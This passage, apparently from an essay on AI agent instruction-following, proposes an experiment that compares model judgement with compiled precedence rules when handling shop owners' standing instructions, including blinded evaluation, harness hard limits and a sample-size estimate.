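In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI accepts part of each argument. It expects ambiguity to cause more problems as models become more capable, which favours explicit rules, but doubts that rules can ever cover everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

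### An experiment to decide between them

The disagreement turns on where agents go wrong. If they misjudge what "routine" covers, a better combining algorithm won't help. If they understand each instruction but choose the wrong one in a conflict, compiling the precedence would. Researchers could separate these errors by varying who supplies the facts and who combines the rules:

| | The model combines the instructions | An algorithm combines compiled rules |
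|---|---|---|
| **The model judges the facts** | Stated precedence | Compiled policy |
| **The owner supplies the facts** | Tests only the model's precedence | Tests only the algorithm |

Shop owners would write their own standing instructions and state any precedence they want. For the compiled versions, they would approve a plain-language translation of the rules. The same model would handle the same simulated requests under all four conditions, using tools that actually change orders, balances and outgoing mail. Each case with a conflict would have an otherwise identical case without the conflicting instruction, as in XIH-Bench. Half the requests should be of a kind the owners hadn't considered when they wrote their instructions, because judgement should have its greatest advantage there.

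The owners would judge the results without knowing which condition produced them. Researchers should count wrong actions, omitted duties and unnecessary questions separately, and record the time each owner spent writing and correcting rules. They should also run half of the trials with hard limits in the harness and compare the money lost, since a limit may make mistakes much less expensive without changing their number.

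The test would need about 590 independent requests per condition to reliably distinguish a 5% rate of wrong actions from a 2% rate, and more if each owner supplies many similar requests.
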